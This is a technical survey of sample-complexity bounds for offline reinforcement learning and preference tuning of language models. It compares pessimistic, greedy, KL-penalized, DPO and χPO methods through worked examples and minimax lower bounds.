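| 1 trillion | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proof again uses Le Cam's method to show that the expected loss is at least ½(1 + Δ)(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the dataset's distribution when u is the better action and its distribution when v is. With a million middle states, Δ = 0.001 and 100 records from each stage, TV is at most 0.16, so the loss is at least 0.42. Guessing between u and v would lose about 0.5.

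In the two-response bandit, a learner that couldn't detect a gap lost no more than the gap itself, so very small gaps were harmless. Here, a learner that misses a tiny gap in Q\* can lose about 1, and the smaller the gap, the harder that loss is to avoid.

This version would be easy to solve with complete trajectories, since each one shows both the first action and the final state. Liu, Snyder and Wei therefore add more middle layers, each with an action that moves the process to a random state from either group. The data-collecting policy takes this action half the time, so in almost every long trajectory the final state no longer depends on the first action. The requirement is then of order min{2^H, √S, 1/Δ²}/ε, divided by a polynomial in the number of steps H, even though the best policy's coefficient is still at most 4.

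### Estimating values and deciding safely

Along the best policy's path, all four candidates satisfy the Bellman equation to within Δ before the learner has seen any data. Estimating values is almost trivial in this problem, and yet the learner doesn't know what to do. Liu, Snyder and Wei separate these two difficulties in a general bound:

loss ≤ decision complexity + γ × estimation error.

The estimation error is the largest squared Bellman error, along the best policy's path, of any candidate that the data haven't ruled out. It is usually of order C/n. The decision complexity is the loss of the safest policy in the worst environment that fits a remaining candidate. Before taking the worst case, we subtract from the loss γ times the disagreement between each environment and the candidates, where the learner chooses the weight γ.

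In the hard instance, the disagreement is only about Δ², so γ must be of order 1/Δ² to offset a loss of about 1. The estimation term is then small only if n is well above 1/Δ², the value-gap term in the lower bound.

The form of pessimism matters too. Suppose there is one state with two actions, x and y, and two candidates for Q\* remain. The first values x at 1 and y at 0, and the second values x at 0.49 and y at 0.51. Some published methods pick the candidate whose best value is lowest, which is the second, and so choose y. If the first candidate is true, that choice loses 1. Choosing x loses at most 0.02 under either candidate. Comparing policies by their worst case, as the pessimistic learner for preference data does, leads to x. This comparison is harder with several steps, because Q\* gives the value of acting optimally, not the value of a more cautious policy. The algorithm of Liu,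 Snyder and Wei works around this by considering every environment whose Q\* is still a candidate.

They give three conditions, each of which limits the decision complexity. The first is that the best action beats the others by a fixed margin in every state. The second, for continuous actions, is that the value falls at some minimum rate as the action moves away from the best one, so near-ties occur only between similar actions. The third is a penalty for leaving the reference policy, which makes the optimal policy change smoothly with the value function. With the penalty included, the loss is then of order √(C/n), although the constants grow without limit as the penalty shrinks.

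Each of these still needs one of three ways to control the estimation error. The first is Bellman completeness, and the second is a function class that contains the ratio between the best policy's occupancy and the data's. The third applies when a few dimensions describe the candidates' average errors under every policy, but it needs data from many policies, with two independent records from each.

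A richer function class can also help. Earlier work proved that coverage of the best policy suffices if the class is Bellman complete and contains the value function of every policy, not just the optimal one. In the hard instance, the policy that always ends with z has value 0 from group A and 1 from group B, so its value function identifies which group each state belongs to. But a class that is realizable for every possible division into groups must contain a different function for each division. The logarithm of the number of functions is about 0.69 per middle state, so guarantees that depend on this logarithm again grow with the number of states.

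### Which limits apply to one-step preference tuning

Huang and colleagues' result applies directly to a language model that gives one response per prompt, because it doesn't require a sequence of decisions. It assumes only that the learner aims for a policy that no other policy beats, and that the preference labels need not follow a reward function. Assuming the Bradley–Terry model removes the difficulty only if people's preferences actually follow it.

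The result of Liu, Snyder and Wei depends on sequential structure. In a one-step problem, Q\* is the reward function, so each candidate for Q\* determines the value of every policy, and a pessimistic learner can compare policies directly. Generating a response token by token doesn't recreate the construction either if the state is the whole text so far, because the learner already knows which state each token leads to. The construction is more relevant to a language model that acts through tools, because a website or program determines what happens next and the stored state may omit the steps that led to it.

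## What can a better algorithm or a KL penalty change?

No algorithm can guarantee a loss below order √(C/n) on every one-step problem where the best policy has coefficient C. Some common training methods do far worse than this on data that a better algorithm could use well. Changing the objective can give a faster rate, but only for the new objective, not for true reward.

### One misleading label

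Greedy learners usually fit their reward model by maximum likelihood, which means picking the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, built a problem where this fails and pessimism succeeds on the same preference data. It has one prompt and four responses. The reward depends on two features, the first worth −1 and the second worth 0.1:

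| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| a2 | Yes | No | −1 |
| a3 | No | No | 0 |
| a4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons between a1 and a2, which differ only in the second feature, and a single comparison between a2 and a3, which differ only in the first. Although a3 is better than a2 by 1, the labeller has about a 27% chance of preferring a2. If that happens and n is large, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight. The greedy learner then chooses a1 or a2 and loses at least 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that its expected loss is at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are. For large n it is close to 0.27, because the extra comparisons give no information about the first feature.

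One label can't rule out a strongly negative weight for the first feature, so a pessimistic learner gives a1 and a2 low scores. The data determine the second feature's weight to within about 1/√n, which is enough to tell that a4 is slightly better than a3. With high probability, the pessimistic learner's loss is of order 1/√n, even though a4 never appears in the data. Coverage here is measured through features. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching minimax bound for linear rewards. The dataset contained the information needed to avoid a large loss, so the greedy learner's failure is due to its algorithm.

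### Why greedy rules can still be minimax optimal

In some classes of problems, greedy rules roughly match pessimistic ones in the worst case. For bandits with observed rewards, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules are all minimax optimal, up to constants and logarithms. Their class of problems fixes how often each action appears in the data and allows any action to be the best.

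A small calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose the data contain 10,000 scores for a common action and 100 for a rare one, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The greedy rule picks the action with the higher average. The optimistic rule first adds one standard error to each average, and the pessimistic rule subtracts one. Choosing the gap between the actions that hurts each rule most gives these expected losses:

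| Rule | Worst loss if the rare action is better | Worst loss if the common action is better |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Optimistic | 0.004 | 0.046 |
| Pessimistic | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The rules' worst cases differ by only a small factor, and all of them scale with 1/√100, the uncertainty about the rare action. If either action may be the better one, pessimism has no advantage, and in this example the greedy rule has the smallest worst case.

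Pessimism differs from other algorithms in where its losses fall. It does badly when the rare action is the best, which is when C is large and every algorithm does badly on some problem, but it does well when the common action is the best and C is close to 1. Similarly, in the problem with four responses, if the first feature could be worth either +1 or −1, one label about it would leave every algorithm with a constant loss on one of the two problems, and the greedy learner's constant loss would be minimax optimal. If the class contains only problems where the data cover the best response well, that loss is avoidable, but the greedy learner still incurs it. Xiao and colleagues propose a criterion that accounts for how hard it is to estimate the best action's value, and it favours pessimism.

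### What a KL penalty allows

Language-model training rarely computes a worst case over reward functions. It usually relies on a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and maximizes

J(π) − β × KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref. The best policy for this objective is

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

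If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-penalized policy's coverage ratio can be as large as e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose the reference policy gives some response once in 10,000 times, and a fitted reward model rates it 1 and everything else 0. The penalized policy then gives that response 69% of the time. This would be true whether the rating was based on thousands of labels or none, because the penalty doesn't depend on the amount of evidence.

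DPO needs no separate reward model because the formula above can be solved for the reward. Every policy is optimal for the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO looks for the policy whose implicit rewards make the labels most probable.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that this is not enough to control what happens outside the data. Suppose there are three responses, and the reference policy gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third. The labels depend only on the difference between the first two rewards. If we halve the probabilities of both responses, the difference between their implicit rewards and the fit to the labels stay the same, but half of the policy's probability moves to the third response, which nobody has judged.

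Song and colleagues show that DPO can still fail even when the implicit rewards themselves, and not just their differences, are required to be accurate. With β = 0.1, implicit rewards that are too low by 0.01 correspond to probabilities that are 9.5% too low, and the missing 9.5% can go to the third response. The KL divergence is then infinite and the penalized objective is −∞.

That result is somewhat less dramatic in terms of true reward, because if rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving 9.5% of the probability lowers the average true reward by at most 0.095. The proposition also doesn't show that training will find a policy that fails, only that one meeting the accuracy condition exists. Its existence still means that accuracy on the data alone can't give DPO a guarantee.

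All-policy coverage fixes this problem. If every policy's coefficient is at most C_all, Song and colleagues show that DPO's loss on the penalized objective is at most of order C_all × √(mean squared error of the implicit rewards). But if every possible policy is included, C_all is at least the number of possible responses, which is already 125 trillion for three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

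Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model, then trains the policy on it with a KL penalty. Song and colleagues call this online because the policy generates new responses during training, but the fitted model scores them and nobody collects new labels. If the fitted rewards lie between −R and R, the final policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R/β, so the data need to cover only the policies within that bound. This is an improvement over DPO, though the set of policies can still be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20, and the set includes a policy that always gives a response with reference probability e^(−20), or about two in a billion.

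Song and colleagues conjectured that single-policy coverage is not enough for two-stage RLHF, because a KL penalty is too weak to produce pessimism. They also proposed HyPO, a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from the policy's own unlabelled responses. The added penalty addresses the responses that DPO's loss ignores, but it is still a KL penalty.

### Losing to a response that makes up half the data

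Huang and colleagues constructed a problem that supports the conjecture. For a dataset of n comparisons, one prompt has these four responses and two candidate reward functions:

| Response | π_ref | Reward under r1 | Reward under r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare 1 | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare 2 | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | The rest | 0 | 0 |

Suppose r1 is the true reward. No method can reliably match the policy that always gives the first rare response, because that policy has C = 2n. But the policy that always gives the safe response has C = 2, so a good algorithm should perform nearly as well as it does.

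When n is large, there is about a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and maximum likelihood may settle on r2. DPO and two-stage RLHF lead to the same policy here, the KL-penalized optimum for r2. With n = 1,000, it behaves as follows:

| β | Gives the safe response | Gives the second rare response | Loss against always safe |
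|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0.067 |
| 0.145 | 94% | 3% | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.2% | 0.135 |

If β is small, the policy shifts heavily towards a response that has no judgments in the data, while a large β keeps it so close to the reference policy that it still gives the poor response. An intermediate value, β = 1/log n (natural logarithm, here 0.145), works quite well, with a loss of about 1/√n. So this prompt alone doesn't show that a well-tuned KL penalty fails.

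Huang and colleagues therefore add a second, equally common prompt, where the safe response is only slightly better than the others (by 0.05 for n = 1,000). β has to be small to exploit this difference. At β = 0.145, the policy gives the safe response only 59% of the time on this prompt, compared with 50% for the reference policy. No β suits both prompts, and if ties between reward functions go against the learner, the loss is at least of order 1/log n for every β, with at least a small constant probability. Halving a loss of order 1/√n takes four times as many comparisons, whereas halving one of order 1/log n takes n² comparisons, or a million instead of a thousand.

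DPO+SFT, a popular correction, fails because of the same problem. It adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO's objective, which rewards the policy for keeping the reference policy's responses likely. A genuinely pessimistic method fixes a policy first and then finds the reward function least favourable to it. The derivation of DPO+SFT reverses this order to get a formula that is easy to train on, so it starts with a reward function and then takes the policy that is optimal for that one function.

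In the example, a policy chosen before the reward function would avoid both rare responses, since each earns no reward under one of the two functions. After the swap, the method may pick r2 and then favour the second rare response. The swap is harmless if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. The average of r1 and r2 rates both rare responses at 0.5, and the method would select it because the policy has less to gain under it. Neural networks generally don't form a convex class, so the guarantee for the original pessimistic method doesn't carry over to DPO+SFT.

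### How χPO obtains single-policy coverage

To fix this, Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that grows as fast as the possible error. They replace the KL divergence with C^π, the average version of the policy's coverage coefficient, which equals the χ²-divergence from π_ref up to a constant shift and scale. A short calculation shows why this works for a learner that fits a reward model and then maximizes the fitted reward minus βC^π.

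Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences on pairs from the reference policy. With n comparisons it is of order 1/√n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in a policy's estimated value, measured relative to π_ref, is at most ε√C^π. Now take a comparator with coefficient C. Its penalized estimate can fall below its true value by at most

ε√C + βC.

For the learned policy, with coefficient Ĉ, the danger is in the other direction. Its penalized estimate can exceed its true value by at most

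ε√Ĉ − βĈ ≤ ε²/(4β).

This holds however large Ĉ is, because βĈ eventually outgrows ε√Ĉ. A KL penalty gives no such protection, since the KL divergence is never more than log Ĉ, which grows much more slowly than √Ĉ. The learned policy has the highest penalized estimate of all, so

loss ≤ ε√C + βC + ε²/(4β).

The term βC is the bias, which arises because the penalty makes a good comparator look worse than it is. The last term is the overoptimization error, which remains because the learner tends to choose policies whose value it overestimates. Raising β increases the bias and reduces the overoptimization error. The best choice is β = ε/(2√C), which makes the whole bound 2ε√C, or order √(C/n). This matches the rate in the lower bound, and the bound only requires the data to cover the comparator.

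That choice of β depends on C, and so on which comparator the user has in mind. With ε = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

| β | Bound for a comparator with C = 4 | Bound for a comparator with C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025, tuned to C = 4 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.0005, tuned to C = 100 | 0.072 | 0.20 |

Without knowing C, one can set β in proportion to 1/√n, but the guarantee is then of order C/√n instead of √(C/n), so a comparator with C = 100 needs up to 100 times as much data. In principle, tuning β to the comparator with the highest value after subtracting its own error bound can give the better rate for all comparators at once. But finding that comparator requires knowing the true values, and Huang and colleagues note that they don't know how to choose this β from the data.

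Their main algorithm, χPO, achieves the same trade-off without a separate reward model. It replaces the logarithm of the coverage ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. The χ² penalty adds the ratio. The logarithm has to stay because the χ² penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the formula that converts policies into rewards fails. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the largest coverage ratio of the optimal policy falls from about 22,000 to about 9. The response with reference probability 1 in 10,000 drops from 69% of the KL-penalized policy's outputs to less than 0.1% of the new policy's. In Huang and colleagues' summarization experiments, χPO also held up better than DPO over longer training.

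The full bound for χPO has a further factor of V × e^(2R), where V is the largest difference between the implicit rewards of two responses. For R = 5, e^(2R) is about 22,000, and the number of comparisons the bound requires grows with the square of e^(2R). The basic lower bound has no such factor. In its hard pair of problems, the two responses have almost equal rewards, and labels are most informative about a small difference when rewards are that close.

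At least some of the exponential factor reflects a real difficulty. Suppose two good responses each make up 1% of the data and have rewards near 5, while a poor one with reward 0 makes up the rest. The learner needs to find out which good response is slightly better, but only about 2 comparisons in 10,000 are between the two good responses. Most other comparisons that include a good response are between it and the poor one, and the good response wins 99.3% of these whether its reward is 5 or slightly more. Adding up the KL divergences, as in Le Cam's method, shows that the learner needs about 27 times as many comparisons as it would if the common response also had a reward near 5. This falls well short of proving that a factor of e^(2R) in the loss is necessary, so the true dependence on R could be much milder than χPO's bound suggests.

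### A faster rate for a different objective

So far the penalty has been a means to high true reward. One can also treat the penalized objective as the goal and measure the learner's loss against its maximizer, π_β. Someone might want this if staying near the reference policy has value in itself, for example because it keeps the text fluent.

The statistics then change, because small errors cost very little. For a policy π̂, the loss on the KL-penalized objective is exactly β × KL(π̂‖π_β). Suppose π_β gives a response with probability p, and the learner's estimate of that response's reward is off by e. This shifts the log-odds of the response by e/β, and the loss is approximately

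p(1 − p) × e²/(2β).

An error of e in the estimated reward can cause a loss of order e in true reward, but the loss in the KL-regularized objective is of order e²/β. Halving the error therefore cuts the regularized loss by three quarters. For a response that the data cover with coefficient C, e² is of order C/n, so the regularized loss falls like C/(βn) instead of √(C/n).

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that this fast rate needs coverage of only one policy, π_β. Their main theorems assume observed rewards, and they extend the approach to Bradley–Terry comparisons. To get a loss of at most ε on the KL-penalized objective, for small enough ε, their pessimistic algorithm needs on the order of

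D²/(βε)

records, leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the reward class. D² measures how well the data cover π_β, taking into account which reward functions are possible.

Earlier proofs of the fast rate needed all-policy coverage because they bounded the loss by the squared reward error under some policy between π_β and the learned one, and that intermediate policy might give high probability to responses with badly overestimated rewards. Zhao and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward estimates so that, with high probability, none is too high. The more the learner underestimates a response's reward, the less often the intermediate policy produces that response, so the average squared error is largest under π_β and it is enough for the data to cover π_β.

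Their lower bound confirms that coverage still matters. For β below about 0.36 and any C between 2 and e^(1/(4β)), every algorithm needs at least on the order of

C × min{1/(βε), 1/ε²}

records on some problem where π_β has a coefficient of at most C, again for small enough ε and leaving out the factor for the size of the reward class. With C = 100, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, and constants set to 1, this is 200,000 records, compared with a million at the rate 1/ε². The two bounds don't match perfectly, because D² and C are different quantities, and D² can exceed C by a factor as large as the number of prompts times the number of responses.

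### Penalties that remove coverage from the bound

The KL divergence belongs to a family of penalties called f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the coverage ratio:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_{π_ref}[f(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

For KL, f(z) = z log z, whose curvature 1/z fades as the ratio z grows. For χ², f(z) = (z − 1)²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. A function whose curvature is at least α everywhere is called α-strongly convex. For penalties of this kind, Zhao and colleagues prove that on the order of

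1/(αβε)

records are enough for small ε, up to logarithms and the size of the reward class, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. No coverage coefficient appears, and their algorithm isn't pessimistic. It fits the rewards by least squares and maximizes the penalized objective as if the fit were correct.

The coefficient disappears under a strongly convex penalty because the loss depends on reward errors averaged under π_ref, the distribution the data came from. An error of e in a response's reward changes its coverage ratio by at most about e/(αβ), so a response that π_ref rarely gives stays rare, and the total loss is of order 1/(αβ) times the average squared error. Under a KL penalty, the same error changes the ratio in proportion to its size, and the average is taken under π_β, which can give a badly estimated response far more often than π_ref does. In Zhao and colleagues'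 simulations with two-action and linear bandits, the loss depended on coverage under a KL penalty but hardly at all under a χ² penalty once there were enough data.

### Why the limit on true reward survives

A rate of 1/n with no coverage coefficient doesn't contradict the lower bound of order √(C/n), because the KL penalty makes the best policies for the two problems in the original hard pair almost the same. Suppose again that C = 100 and the gap is 0.1, so the reference policy gives response A 1% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the best penalized policy gives A only 6.9% of the time in A-better and 0.14% in A-worse.

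A learner could therefore return the reference policy without using any labels, and its penalized loss would be about 0.002 in A-better and 0.0006 in A-worse. Its loss in true reward would be 0.099 in A-better. With β fixed, even a learner that had unlimited data and found the penalized optimum exactly would still lose 0.093 in true reward there, which is nearly all of the available gain.

To get more true reward, one has to reduce β, and this slows down learning. For any comparator π*, the loss in true reward is at most

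β × D(π*‖π_ref) + the learner's loss on the penalized objective,

where D is the penalty in use. If the comparator always gives the best response to a single prompt, D is log C for KL and (C − 1)/2 for χ². Combining these costs with the fast rates gives a rough calculation for a problem with a few responses, ignoring constants in the rates and the requirement that ε be small enough:

| Penalty | Cost of the penalty in true reward | Loss from limited data | Sum with the best β |
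|---|---|---|---|
| KL, with pessimistic estimates | β log C | C/(βn) | Order √(C log C/n) |
| χ² | β(C − 1)/2 | 1/(βn) | Order √(C/n) |

In the χ² row, C appears in the loss from the penalty rather than the loss from limited data. These two losses are the bias and the overoptimization error, respectively, in χPO's guarantee. In the KL row, the loss from the penalty is smaller, but C multiplies the loss from limited data. As the lower bound requires, the two losses in each row sum to at least order √(C/n) when β is chosen for true reward.

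## Does structure in the reward function remove the limit?

The lower bound of order √(C/n) comes from two problems that differ only in the reward of a rare response. Both problems belong to the class because nothing ties that reward to the rewards of other responses. Most reward models do tie them together. A common design, according to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), keeps the architecture of a language model but replaces its last layer with a linear head, which outputs one number for a prompt and response. The layers below the head turn each response into a list of d numerical features φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

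r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

If the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, labels about one response also carry information about others with related features. Zhu and colleagues study this model with fixed features, so the learner only has to find the weights w. In practice, training can adjust the features too.

### Judging a response that never appears

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation, and the three possible responses contain zero, one and two worked examples. The first feature counts the examples and the second is zero for all three responses, so their feature vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The reference policy gives each of the first two responses with probability 1/2 and never gives the third.

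If the weight on the first feature is 0.5, the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. About half of 1,000 comparisons are between no example and one example, and the learner can use these to estimate the weight with a standard error of about 0.09. It then estimates that the response with two examples has a reward about 1 higher than the response with none, with a standard error of 0.18. A learner that relies on the linear model will almost always choose the response with two examples, which is the right choice even though its C is infinite.

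Some loss remains because the labels are noisy. If the weight is close to zero, the learner may get its sign wrong and choose two examples when none would be better. With 10,000 comparisons and the least favourable weight, the expected loss is about 0.01. This loss shrinks like 1/√n and does not depend on any density ratio.

### A feature that never varies in the data

Now suppose the response with two examples also contains a little jargon, which the second feature measures, so its features are (2, ε). The other two responses contain none. Consider two problems in which the first weight is 0, and let the second weight be +B in one problem and −B in the other. The two responses in the data have reward 0 in both problems, so every label is a fair coin flip. The unseen response has reward +εB in the first problem and −εB in the second.

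As in the earlier case of a response that never appears, the labels can't distinguish the two problems, and the learner's losses on them sum to the difference in reward at stake, here εB. Every algorithm therefore has an expected loss of at least

εB/2

on one of them, however many comparisons it has. With ε = 0.1 and B = 2, this is 0.1.

The unknown second weight matters only if it could change which response is best. Suppose the labels show that the first weight is 0.5, so the unseen response has reward 1 + εB or 1 − εB and the best alternative has reward 0.5. If εB = 0.2, the unseen response is better in both cases. A known bound on the size of the weights can therefore be as useful as more data.

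### Feature coverage

We measure coverage for linear rewards by comparing the learner's error on the data with the error it can cause in a policy's value. Let Σ be the average of δδᵀ over the pairs in the data, where δ is the difference between the two responses' features. If the learner's weights are wrong by u, its mean squared error in predicting reward differences on those pairs is uᵀΣu.

Let φ_π be the average features of the comparator's responses, and let v be the features of some baseline. The error in the comparator's value, relative to the baseline, is u · (φ_π − v). The feature coverage coefficient Λ is defined by the largest possible ratio of the two squared errors:

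Λ² = max over u of [u · (φ_π − v)]² / (uᵀΣu) = (φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v).

So a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the data can cause an error of at most 0.01 × Λ in the comparator's value. In the example, with the response without examples as the baseline, always giving one response has these coefficients:

| Features of the response | C | Λ² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | Infinite | 8 |
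| (10, 0) | Infinite | 200 |
| (2, 0.1) | Infinite | Infinite |

The baseline is necessary because labels depend only on differences in reward. Without it, a feature with the same value in every response would make Λ infinite, even though its weight has no effect on which response is best. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

Linear structure can't make the coverage coefficient worse. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and v is the average of that policy's features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Λ² ≤ (C − 1)/2, where C is the average version of the coverage coefficient. The two sides are equal for the original responses A and B, which share no features, but Λ² can also be far smaller than (C − 1)/2. If the reference policy gives the response with two examples once in 1,000 times and splits the rest evenly, C for that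 response is 1,000, so (C − 1)/2 is about 500, while Λ² is about 4.5.

An infinite Λ also doesn't always mean a large loss, since εB/2 is small when ε is small. Zhu and colleagues account for this in their guarantee by adding a small constant λ to the diagonal of Σ. In the jargon example, if λ shrinks like 1/√n, their bound falls to order εB as the dataset grows, which is the same order as the unavoidable loss.

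### The lower bound in terms of features

For a comparator with feature coverage Λ, the pessimistic learner of Zhu and colleagues has a loss of at most order

Λ√(d/n),

leaving out a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The factor d arises because the learner has to estimate d weights. Their matching lower bound states that for d above 6, Λ of at least 2 and enough data, there is a set of features for which every algorithm loses at least this order on some problem where the best policy's coefficient is at most Λ.

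Their proof gives each of d/3 prompts its own features, so labels for one prompt don't help with another. Each prompt has a rare response, a common response and a baseline, and every comparison is between the baseline and one of the other two. For d = 30, Λ = 10 and n = 100,000, each of the ten prompts has 10,000 comparisons, 200 of which involve the rare response. The rare response is either better or worse than the common one by about 0.1. Each prompt is about as hard as the earlier worked example with 198 useful pairs, where the best rule chose wrongly 24% of the time.

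The hard linear problems are therefore ones whose features connect very little. Other sets of d features may be easier, but linearity alone doesn't remove the limit, because a learner that knows only d and Λ can't guarantee a loss below order Λ√(d/n).

The dimension d can matter as much as coverage. With 4,096 features, Λ = 3 and constants set to 1, reducing the loss to 0.1 takes about 3.7 million comparisons. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) establishes the minimax rate for estimating rewards with only a few nonzero weights from comparisons, and proposes efficient estimators that penalize the sum of the weights' absolute values. In sparse problems generally, a number of order k log(d/k) replaces d, where k is the number of nonzero weights. With 20 nonzero weights out of 4,096, k log(d/k) is about 106.

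The paper leaves to future work whether policies trained on these estimates are optimal. Sparsity can't remove the coverage problem in any case, because both reward functions in the jargon example have only one nonzero weight, and the learner could know this without knowing its sign.

### When only a few directions are badly covered

Λ combines the uncertainty in all directions of the feature space into one number, which Li, Ma and Srebro show can overstate the difficulty. They work with observed rewards, so their Σ averages φφᵀ over single actions instead of differences between pairs, and they use no baseline. In their setting, Λ is the ℓ2 norm of the best policy's average feature vector after rescaling by Σ^(−1/2), and Λ₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the same vector.

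For example, with d = 100, the list could be a single 10 followed by 99 zeros, or a hundred 1s. Λ is 10 in both cases, but Λ₁ is 10 in the first and 100 in the second. Li, Ma and Srebro propose a pessimistic rule that allows for error in each coordinate separately. Its loss is at most of order Λ₁/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million records, Λ₁/√n is 0.01 for the first list and 0.1 for the second, while Λ√(d/n) is 0.1 for both.

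Their lower bounds cover a whole family of such measures. Let Λ_q be the q-norm of the list, and choose p so that 1/p + 1/q = 1. For large enough Λ_q and n, every algorithm loses at least order

d^(1/p) × Λ_q/√n

on some problem within that limit. Setting q = 2 gives Λ√(d/n), and q = 1 gives Λ₁/√n. The new rule matches all of these bounds at once, up to logarithms. The more usual rule based on Λ does not, and on one problem they construct it loses about √d times as much.

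However, Λ₁ depends on the coordinates used to describe the features. Rotating the coordinates can change Λ₁ by a factor of up to √d, even though the rotation changes neither the rewards nor the data. The best choice of coordinates is an open question.

Feature coverage can also give a more pessimistic bound than the density ratio for the same data. Suppose there are 100 equally common states and the data come from an expert who always chooses correctly. Then C is 1, and the best possible loss is of order S/n, or 0.01 for 10,000 records. Λ₁ is 10 for these data, and the lower bound for all problems with Λ₁ up to 10 is of order 0.1. That larger class includes datasets with C of at least 2, on which copying the recorded actions may fail.

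### Features shared across a sequence of states

In a linear Markov decision process, both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. A learner can then use records from one state to predict what will happen in another. For this setting, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* measures the uncertainty about an action at step h by

√(φ(s, a)ᵀ M_h⁻¹ φ(s, a)),

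where M_h is the sum of φφᵀ over all records for that step, plus the identity matrix. If states and actions share no features, this is just 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records of that action in that state. With 99 records it is 0.1.

The loss of the paper's pessimistic algorithm is at most of order dH times the sum of this uncertainty along the best policy's path, ignoring logarithms, where H is the number of steps. The lower bound is that for every algorithm there is a linear process and a dataset on which the expected ratio of the loss to this sum is at least a constant. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of order dH.

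Li, Ma and Srebro also point out that the hard problems in that proof have an essentially constant Λ, so they don't establish how the loss grows as coverage gets worse. A bound by Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021) has a similar limitation because it considers only Λ = d, where the loss is of order d^(3/2)/√n. This is consistent with Λ√(d/n), but also with d^(−98.5) × Λ^100/√n. The bounds by Li, Ma and Srebro let Λ vary and so establish how the loss depends on it, but only for one-step problems.

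### When the best response is clearly better

Another kind of structure limits how close the competing rewards can be. The original proof chooses a gap of √(C/n), which shrinks as n grows. If the best response always beats every other by at least Δ, the proof can't do this once √(C/n) is below Δ. For the two-response problem, it then gives a lower bound of

(Δ/4) × e^(−nΔ²/C).

This falls exponentially with n, but only after n exceeds C/Δ². For Δ = 0.1, that threshold is 10,000 comparisons when C = 100 and a million when C = 10,000. If the rare response never appears, the gap doesn't help, and every algorithm loses at least Δ/2 on one of the two problems.

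Li, Ma and Srebro use a fixed gap between rewards to refute a published claim that Λ₁ determines the rate on each individual problem. Suppose two actions are equally common in the data and have rewards of exactly 1 and 0. Λ₁ is then √2, so the claim would imply a loss of order 1/√n. But for any alternative problem, some rule has an exponentially small loss on both that problem and the original.

With many prompts, the exponential rate disappears even if every prompt has the same gap, because some prompts may be rare. Suppose the uncertain choice comes up on a fraction q of prompts. Choosing wrongly there costs qΔ on average, so a loss of ε is possible when q is about ε/Δ. The dataset contains on the order of nq/C useful comparisons, and the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² of them. It therefore needs

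n of order C/(qΔ²) = C/(εΔ).

With C = 100, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, C/(Δε) is a million comparisons, compared with 100 million for C/ε². The requirement falls by a factor of Δ/ε but is still proportional to C.

Wang, Cui and Du (2022), in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for processes with H steps and S states. Every algorithm needs on the order of H²SC/(εΔ) trajectories in the worst case, where Δ is the smallest nonzero difference in long-term value between the best action and another. A pessimistic algorithm needs H⁴SC/(εΔ), ignoring logarithms, and doesn't require Δ as an input.

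Finding an exactly optimal policy also requires enough data on every state and action that policy encounters. Wang and colleagues assume that each state-action pair the policy visits appears in the data with probability at least P at the relevant step. On the order of H³/(PΔ²) trajectories are then enough, and on the order of H/(PΔ²) are necessary in the worst case. A small C doesn't guarantee a large P. Data from a perfect expert have C = 1, but if the expert reaches some state once in a million trajectories, P is at most one in a million.

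In *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues (2023) prove upper and lower bounds for linear processes that both fall like 1/(Δn), ignoring logarithms. But the lower bound grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient κ and the upper bound in proportion to κ³, so for κ = 10 these factors are 10 and 1,000.

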